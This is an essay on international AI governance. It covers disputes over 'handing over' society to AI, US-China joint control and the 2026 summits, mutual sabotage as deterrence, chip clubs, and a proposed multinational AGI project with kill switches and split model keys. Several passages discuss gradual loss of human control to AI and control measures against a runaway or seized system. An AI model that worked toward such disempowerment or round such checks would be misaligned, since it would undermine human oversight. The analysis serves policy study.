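- **OpenAI:** Sam Altman, its chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and said people must stay in control as systems become more capable.
- **Microsoft:** Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, sided with Amodei, who had accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

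Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops Grok, repeated his prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". He has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

So no company openly defended letting AI govern, and the remaining dispute is partly about whether their opposition is sincere. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. An engineer at a large AI laboratory told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he did not prefer rule by AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude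 the "silent consensus" and rejects it. He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball notes that people who expected AI to displace humans quickly would have predicted far more unemployment by now.

A more basic difficulty is that governing consists largely of tasks that AI could take over. A finance ministry forecasts revenue, drafts budgets and looks for fraud. It could have good reasons to hand each of these tasks to AI, yet end up with a minister approving documents that no human could assess. The minister could still legally reject them, but might have no basis for doing so.

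Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Thomas Smith, who describes how officials could lose the ability to judge for themselves without anyone making a mistake. If a machine's advice is reliably better than an official's own judgment, it is often rational to follow it. But always following it may weaken that judgment, especially if officials have to justify only their disagreements with the machine. Smith adds that Kant blamed people's dependence on others' judgment on a lack of courage. That explanation does not fit a series of individually sound decisions, so urging officials to be braver would not solve the problem.

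Delegation to AI is less dangerous while people can reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. An authority could guard against this by keeping trained staff who regularly did the work without AI. That would be slow and expensive, and the human decisions might be worse, so the authority would always have a reason to stop.

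Rejecting a handover also does not provide an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have no better one. He sees not building superintelligence as the only way to avoid a handover that isn't at least as bad. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI so that people can stay in control. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a limit on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

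A global authority could make a handover of control to AI more or less likely. With many independent governments, some could keep humans in charge and show the others what they had lost, whereas a single authority could hand over everything in one decision. But competition between governments is one of the strongest reasons to delegate to AI. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. An authority without adversaries would not have this reason, and could let people decide slowly.

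## Joint control by the United States and China

The United States and China could try to control AI together without creating an authority above themselves. Joint rule by two or more great powers over a matter that affects everyone is called a condominium. Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a classic study of how states keep order without a world government, describes two ways great powers contribute to order. They manage their relations with each other by preserving a balance of power, avoiding crises and limiting wars. They also use their superiority over everyone else, sometimes by acting together, and Bull treats condominium as one form of this joint action.

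A balance of power requires much less. Bull, following the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, defines it as a situation in which no power is strong enough to lay down the law to the others. This can come about by accident, between rivals who agree on nothing. Members of an alliance promise to help each other against a threat, but they don't rule anyone else by doing so. In a concert, such as the one the European powers formed after defeating Napoleon, great powers consult each other about common problems while each keeps its own policy. Members of a condominium make joint decisions and expect everyone else to obey them. Bull mentions concert and condominium together, and in practice there is no sharp line between them.

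Like the chip treaty's two-member council, a joint US-Chinese authority over AI would not be a singleton as long as either country could leave or refuse to act.

### A treaty that two rivals wrote

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while each had thousands of nuclear weapons to use against the other. For years they disagreed over whether the United States could share such weapons with its allies. The United States had proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, and Soviet leaders feared that this would give West Germany a say in nuclear war. The United States dropped the proposal, and the two sides settled on wording that banned handing over nuclear weapons but allowed American bombs to stay in Europe under American control.

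In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave an 18-nation disarmament committee separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in five months later. Other governments then pressed for changes and won a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

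The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two hostile powers can write rules that most of the world accepts. But the treaty mainly stopped other states from getting weapons that the two powers kept, so both gained from it and gave up little. Controlling AI would be harder because the United States and China would have to restrict their own companies, which are the closest to building something dangerous.

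### The New Hebrides

Britain and France had a worse experience when they shared the daily work of government. From 1906 to 1980 they jointly ruled the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, in a condominium that people called the Pandemonium. Each country had its own resident commissioner, police, schools, hospitals and prisons. Settlers from other countries had to choose which of the two legal systems to live under, while the islanders could not become citizens of either power. A joint court had a British judge, a French judge and a president chosen by the King of Spain.

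Britain and France's joint rule of the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, worked worst in an emergency. In May 1980, two months before independence, rebels took over the main town on the island of Espiritu Santo. Britain and France disagreed about using force, and the troops they eventually sent did little. After independence, the new government brought in soldiers from Papua New Guinea, who ended the revolt within weeks.

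Separate American and Chinese administrations would suit AI even less, because a laboratory in a third country that could choose between American and Chinese inspectors would choose the more lenient ones. The two powers would do better to share only a few tasks, such as setting limits on training and checking that both complied.

### Why two powers might be enough

Two governments have only one relationship to manage. Ten governments that all wanted to monitor each other would have 45, and 193 would have 18,528. An agreement between two governments is also quicker to reach and easier to revise, which matters if AI changes every few months.

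Joint control would also cover most of the organizations that matter. The developers of the strongest public models are all American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said both countries had the capability and responsibility to govern AI well together and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

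Computing power is also concentrated, but very unevenly. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15%, though these covered only a minority of the world's total. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

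Comparing two sites cannot establish the gap between two countries, and a count of data centres in China would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, the estimate suggests that control of AI hardware is closer to being held by one power than shared by two. China's claim to an equal share of control depends more on its models, which trail American models by months, and on its ability to catch up or retaliate.

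The gap in computing power would make it hard to agree on how much each country should give up. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 7. If both cut their use by half, the United States still has about 14 times as much, and China has agreed to stay behind. If both accept a ceiling of 7 units, only the United States has to make cuts, and it loses 93% of its capacity. The naval powers faced this problem in 1922, when they fixed the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships at a ratio of about 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

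### What unanimity leaves open

If the United States and China controlled AI jointly, they would act only where both agreed. As with any unanimity rule, this would keep their joint decisions consistent but leave undecided anything they had not agreed on.

Suppose the United States thinks the next models are dangerous enough to justify a halt but that nobody could verify one, while China thinks a halt could be verified but that the danger doesn't justify it. They agree not to halt, and both think one of the two conditions for a halt is missing, but they disagree about which one. If a new inspection method then convinces the United States that a halt can be verified, the United States will want to halt and China still will not. They will no longer have a joint position, and their earlier agreement gives them no basis for deciding what to do next.

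The two governments would have to agree on the details of a halt as well as on the halt itself. If they had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of five details, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all five would be about 33%.

While the United States and China disagree, the status quo favours continuing the AI race. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, disagreement would instead leave the limits on training in force, but it would also prevent the treaty's council from tightening them as algorithms improved.

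### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Asked afterwards what kind of guardrails he had in mind, Trump said "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Former American officials thought the talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

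The two governments had held a first dialogue by the time Xi visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In a public post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for safeguards at the September summit, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

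At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose. The two armed forces also planned a memorandum on crisis communications, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found no major breakthroughs. The channel could still be valuable if officials get into the habit of using it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be used to talking before a crisis comes.

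On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices in the dialogue for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

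Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments' accounts differ. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both of their September texts, which also differ.

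| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | on "Super Intelligence (SI)", next meeting by November | on AI, next meeting in November |
| Incident channel (September) | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | people involved in major military actions | AI always under human control; nothing on military use |
| New rules (November) | Trump: both leaders want guardrails | closer communication and coordination; no specific rules |

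"SI" and "AI" probably mean the same thing here. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, although the Chinese text does not use the term. The wording could still cause trouble, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary Chinese model helped hackers shut down an American port, officials who wanted to avoid a conversation could say that no superintelligence was involved.

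The military understanding is more important and less clear. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that someone approved a list of targets that morning. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's account of the meeting omits the understanding without denying it, so Bessent's description is the main evidence for it.

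In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a clearer but narrower precedent by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending this principle to all major military action would be a real advance if both governments meant the same thing by it. But even if both followed the rule perfectly, it would not slow the race to build more capable AI.

Reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI describe even less. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's account of an NBC interview in which Trump also said that they "didn't get into the definition". According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Reuters reported that Trump told Fox News the leaders would work on reasonable rules. None of these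 accounts identifies any specific rules, so the leaders seem to have agreed that there should be guardrails without choosing any. Before the meeting, Trump had told an Asia-Pacific gathering that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and competition over chips, and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Yet export restrictions on chips affect what joint control could do. The United States could offer to ease them in return for inspections, but they also encourage China to build its own chips, which American officials would find harder to count than chips sold by Nvidia. Bessent said China was already ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence.

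The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business Reuters listed for that meeting is about tariffs.

These arrangements fall well short of a condominium and are closer to a concert. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and perhaps to follow one principle about war, but they have no joint rule about what AI systems anyone may build.

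### Restraint through sabotage

The two powers might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If China learned that an American project was about to produce a superintelligence, it would fear that the United States would either dominate China or lose control of the system. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Because each would expect to be sabotaged, neither would try to build a superintelligence.

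Sabotage could start covertly, with spies or hackers spoiling a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position. They recommend making it more stable by clarifying how far each side would go, building data centres away from cities, and letting each side see enough of the other's projects to avoid attacking by mistake.

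If it worked, this arrangement would stop either country from racing to build superintelligence, without requiring a treaty or a shared authority. But it would be a balance of power, so it would not give humans unified control of AI. It would not let the two countries decide together what to build instead, who should benefit, or what to do about dangers that do not look like a bid for dominance.

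Critics doubt that it would work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would struggle to see how close a rival was. If each year brought a 2% chance of a false alarm convincing enough to act on, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18%. Abecassis (2025) argues in *Refining MAIM* that AI improving itself would happen too late and be too hard to detect to serve as a trigger, so states would have to draw their red lines earlier. It would be easier to tell when a rival had crossed these earlier lines, but they would also forbid much more ordinary research.

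The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because sabotage has to come at the right moment, before the rival finishes its AI, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs only to show that enough of its missiles would survive. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since a company could keep copies of its model and continue somewhere else. A state with 14 times its rival's computing power might accept some damage and still finish first.

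Defenders can answer that enough fear of provoking a war would deter a would-be winner, even if it thought it might succeed. Such fear helped keep the peace during the Cold War, though it also brought the world close to disaster. The incident channel would be useful whatever else the two governments agreed, because if a data centre caught fire during a crisis, its owners would urgently want to know whether it was an accident.

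### Whether joint control would last

Joint control depends on two governments whose policies may change. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a halt to dangerous AI might have to last for decades. Working-level contacts help reduce the dependence on individual leaders. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements seemed meant to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

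A body with only two members has no one to break a tie. The United States and China could appoint a neutral third party, as Britain and France did for their joint court in the New Hebrides, but neither would be likely to let it decide anything vital. An unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, could also stop AI inspections in Nevada. The two governments could agree to keep AI out of their other disputes, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept up arms control talks during much of the Vietnam War, but each would be tempted to use the inspections as leverage.

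During a long halt, other developers would catch up, and the two powers would also have to invite them to join, pay them to stop or stop them by force. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with China after they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot and did not join until 1992.

### Where it leaves everyone else

Just over a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China, and only Americans, about 4% of the world's people, can vote out either of the governments that would be in charge. For everyone else, joint control would clearly be domination in Pettit's sense, because the two powers could decide what AI other people may have without having to consider their interests. The New Hebrideans were in a similar position under joint British and French rule, with no vote over either government. For people without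 a vote, joint control might even be worse than rivalry, since a small country can sometimes play competing powers off against each other.

The United States has shown little interest in bringing other countries into the discussion. According to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), U.S. officials stripped down the agenda of the Miami summit and presented the meeting of twenty major economies as a backdrop for Trump and Xi. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel. China risks little by taking this position, since it has a veto in the Security Council, but other governments can press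 it to act on what it said.

Bull thought that great powers could keep their special role only if other states accepted it. They had to avoid causing disorder themselves, meet some demands for just change, and give lesser powers a part in managing affairs. He also thought they should not spell out their privileges too plainly, because that would provoke resentment. This advice is awkward for AI, because an informal arrangement would cause less resentment but be harder for outsiders to check. In his 1980 essay *The Great Irresponsibles?*, he doubted that either superpower was behaving like a responsible manager.

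Defenders of joint control can reply that the alternative is a race between the same two powers, not a fair global vote, and that in a race everyone else would have no more say and face a greater risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to accept a deal in an emergency, but a weaker one for letting the two governments keep the power afterward.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests one way to limit joint control by the United States and China. Its members were to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave states without nuclear weapons a chance to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. In 1995 these states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely and lost most of that leverage. A treaty on AI could likewise expire unless a majority of other states renewed it. The two powers could ignore a vote against renewal, but would then have to enforce their rules on countries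 that had formally rejected them.

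## Clubs of a few states

A club starts with states that already trust each other, or at least need to trade with each other, whereas joint control by the United States and China depends on two rivals trusting each other. Members set rules among themselves and use benefits or penalties to influence other states.

The Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way, by cutting off non-members from the trade in CFCs. Members must be able to withhold the benefit from outsiders. They can refuse to sell chips to a country, but they can't stop a country that burns coal from benefiting when others cut their emissions.

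Clubs can grow by themselves once they are big enough. Suppose following the rules reduces a country's income by 10 units a year, and access to each member's market adds 1. A country would then lose by joining a club of eight but gain by joining a club of twelve, and each new member makes the club more attractive to the next. But a country with no AI industry gives up little by promising not to train dangerous systems, while one that hopes to lead the world in AI gives up a great deal and may stay out even after everyone else has joined. Clubs therefore tend to recruit the easy cases first, even though the hard cases matter most if one holdout is enough to cause a disaster.

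### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common export guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws, because they are not a treaty. Since 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons has generally had to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities.

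In the late 1970s France dropped plans to supply South Korea and Pakistan with plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. American pressure probably did at least as much to stop these sales as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The guidelines may also have deterred other sales before anyone proposed them, but these are impossible to count.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to stop much of the trade in nuclear technology. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq bought equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses during the 1980s. The group agreed to control such equipment only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered the Iraqi programme.

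Members also made or claimed exceptions to the group's rules. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. After joining in 2004, China built more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

The group probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it had the support of both superpowers. They belonged to it because neither wanted more nuclear states. Most proposed AI clubs would lack this advantage, since they aim to keep the second-strongest power behind.

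### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an "entente strategy" in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing than to fight a superior opponent. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

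He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of sharing civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is only partly encouraging, since the reactor that made the plutonium for India's nuclear test used American heavy water. AI may be easier to share safely. Canada could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India, but a coalition could sell access to a model that runs in its own data centres and cut off a customer who misused it.

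Amodei revised the plan in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He still wanted to deny China chips, which he called the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, but he also wanted limits on how democracies used AI. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and worried about drone armies with too few "fingers on the button".

By June these limits had become conditions for joining the coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that members share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. He does not list scaling quickly among his six goals, and in September he called for a slower pace.

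A coalition twelve months ahead could pause for almost twelve months and still be first, provided its rivals did not speed up. Anthropic has argued that export controls and similar measures could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. At present the best Chinese models trail by months, which would allow only a short pause.

Members also have to believe that the leader will share. On 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government thinking of giving up its own AI programme in return for access to American models would have to consider whether that access could be suspended too.

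### The chip club

A club could control AI by controlling the supply of advanced hardware, because few countries can make it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they need. If these countries and the United States agreed on who could buy the hardware and the machines that make it, a country they excluded would probably need years to develop substitutes.

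The current version of this club is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and counts 25 by August. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists the Netherlands as a member and describes a separate joint statement with Taiwan. It also lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so membership is not limited to democracies.

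Pax Silica's benefits are mostly commercial. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports plans for a "Pax Pass" for members that ship AI supply-chain products through Panama. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a consultancy's analysis, predicted that members would also get advanced chips, American AI technology and some relief from export controls.

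Pax Silica's entry conditions are weak. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration under the initiative, committing to policies that favor growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Governments that learned to track chips to secure their supply could also use those skills to enforce a limit on training, but so far Pax Silica exists to help its members build more AI.

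States outside a chip club can also punish its members. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners at each stage of AI production. The G7 group dominates semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. The paper rates the two sides as level in AI models. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce.

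The United States, which leads the club, has not followed its own policy consistently. In January 2026 it decided to let Nvidia make AI chips for China, which Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. By November the Commerce Department was tightening its restrictions again. This inconsistency is hard on allies such as the Netherlands, which has restricted ASML's sales to China partly at American request. Dutch exporters lose those sales whether or not the United States sticks to the policy.

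### An Intelsat for AI

A third kind of club would build advanced AI itself. The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought thinks a project that got far enough ahead might become a de facto world government, so it wants the project's rules to be tolerable if this happened. It calls the design a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in its details.

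The founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence would make China more likely to take part. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

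Forethought gives several reasons for starting with democracies. The United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. Authoritarian rule also has less support in the countries most likely to join. In one survey, 31% of people there approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 64% across all 24 countries surveyed.

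Several governments are also harder to corrupt than one. Suppose four leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, and each has a 20% chance of wanting to. If their wishes are independent, the chance that all four want to is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. But their wishes are not fully independent, since political movements spread between democracies. The calculation also fails if one country can take over without the others' help.

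Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. This may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of moral views, but it is a strange way to count people with a stake in the outcome, because the last step adds more than seven billion of them.

The votes would be fixed in advance, because under one person, one vote, a country could gain power by growing its population faster than others. After AGI, a country might create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If a country of 30 million people doubled its voters every month by copying digital citizens, it would overtake a country of 300 million in four months. Fixed votes remove the incentive to do this, though they could become very unfair if populations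 later changed for other reasons.

Forethought's design would also weight votes by investment. Giving each country one vote would give an Icelander more than 800 times as much influence as an American, which is hard to defend as democracy and the United States would never accept. In the design, the United States has 52%, the other founders have 15% between them, and all countries in good standing share 10%. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that do so get no vote.

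These arrangements would be temporary, because people should know more later and could use AI to help design permanent ones. The permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The model is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, not military or scientific ones.

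Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States about 61% of the votes. The United States gave up that majority on schedule under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, which barred any member from casting more than 40%. But the satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, so Intelsat's other members kept their bargaining power. A country that controlled a superintelligence might no longer need its partners by the time they renegotiated.

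Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train large models without permission. They would get a share of the profits, access to the project's AI, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outsiders that broke these conditions would be cut off from AI-related trade. The benefits are meant to give outsiders less reason to steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

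The promise about sovereignty may be hard to believe. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and twenty years later Russia seized Crimea.

### Coherence and power

A loose coalition like Amodei's has no common procedure for making decisions. If each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, the coalition is coherent only while its members agree. Pax Silica has the same problem.

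Forethought's project would be much more coherent, largely because most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). They include deploying a model, releasing it for others to run, and setting limits on the values that developers train into it. A deadlock over deployment would keep the model out of use, which is a fairly safe default. Starting a larger training run is not listed as a major decision, although a supermajority would have to agree on a general safety policy for development.

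The United States could also block any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48%. The two-thirds threshold might not restrain it much. If companies bought all of the last 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to meet the threshold. The other founders' consent would then be the only check on American power.

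Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches. If possible, the project would encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that six of them would have to agree to unlock it. However, if any founder could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and if the founders had to agree, the United States could refuse.

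So if these checks worked, the project would concentrate power less than an American one would. About 9% of the world's people live in the founding countries, compared with 4% in the United States, and they can vote out their own governments. A small minority would still be deciding for everyone else. Forethought acknowledges that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

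### Excluded powers

A club that tries to win gives the countries it excludes a reason to race. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente virtually guarantees a Chinese effort to match it, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either one finishes. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, ban AI it cannot show to be safe and develop controllable tools instead. The United States and China could then press other countries to adopt similar standards.

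One commenter on the essay thought the disagreement depended on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Amodei fears such rule much more than Tegmark does. If AI reliably obeyed its owners, the race Tegmark describes would become an ordinary arms race that somebody could win. That would give both sides more reason to race and the losing side more reason to attack.

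Supporters of a club reply that it can offer its rivals enough to stop racing. Suppose an excluded power thinks it has a 10% chance of winning the race, and values victory at 100 units and defeat at zero. Racing is worth 10 units to it, so the club has to offer more than 10. If the excluded power thinks there is only a 50% chance that the club will keep its promises, the offer has to be worth more than 20. A generous offer can therefore fail because the excluded power doubts the club will honor it. A larger lead for the club makes racing less attractive to its rivals, but it also makes the club's promises easier to break.

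Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed club cannot inspect the places where much of the danger lies, and that countries have little reason to respect rules they had no part in writing. An AI-designed virus would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends. He wants the most dangerous systems to be certified by a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition has.

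A club's defenders can answer that broad institutions are slow and easily blocked. Ryan concedes that verification is hard, citing the talks on biological weapons inspections, which collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work when the United States walked away. Forethought likewise expects a UN-led project to be more legitimate but less feasible, and liable to stalemate in the Security Council. A club can at least start sooner, but it still has to reach the countries that worry Ryan.

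### The cryptography dispute

Clubs also depend on keeping their knowledge secret from outsiders. In late 2026, a dispute over cryptography tested how well even one country could do this. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that Anthropic had identified an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles behind a new generation of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then issued its own warning that preparing for quantum computers was urgent.

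On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their AI had found weaknesses and that they were working with the government (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public but recommended moving faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

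Accounts of the government's role conflict. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that the laboratories had paused their cryptography research under pressure. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing down technology and said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff.

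The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA's statement about spies supports this, and outsiders can also make the same discovery independently.

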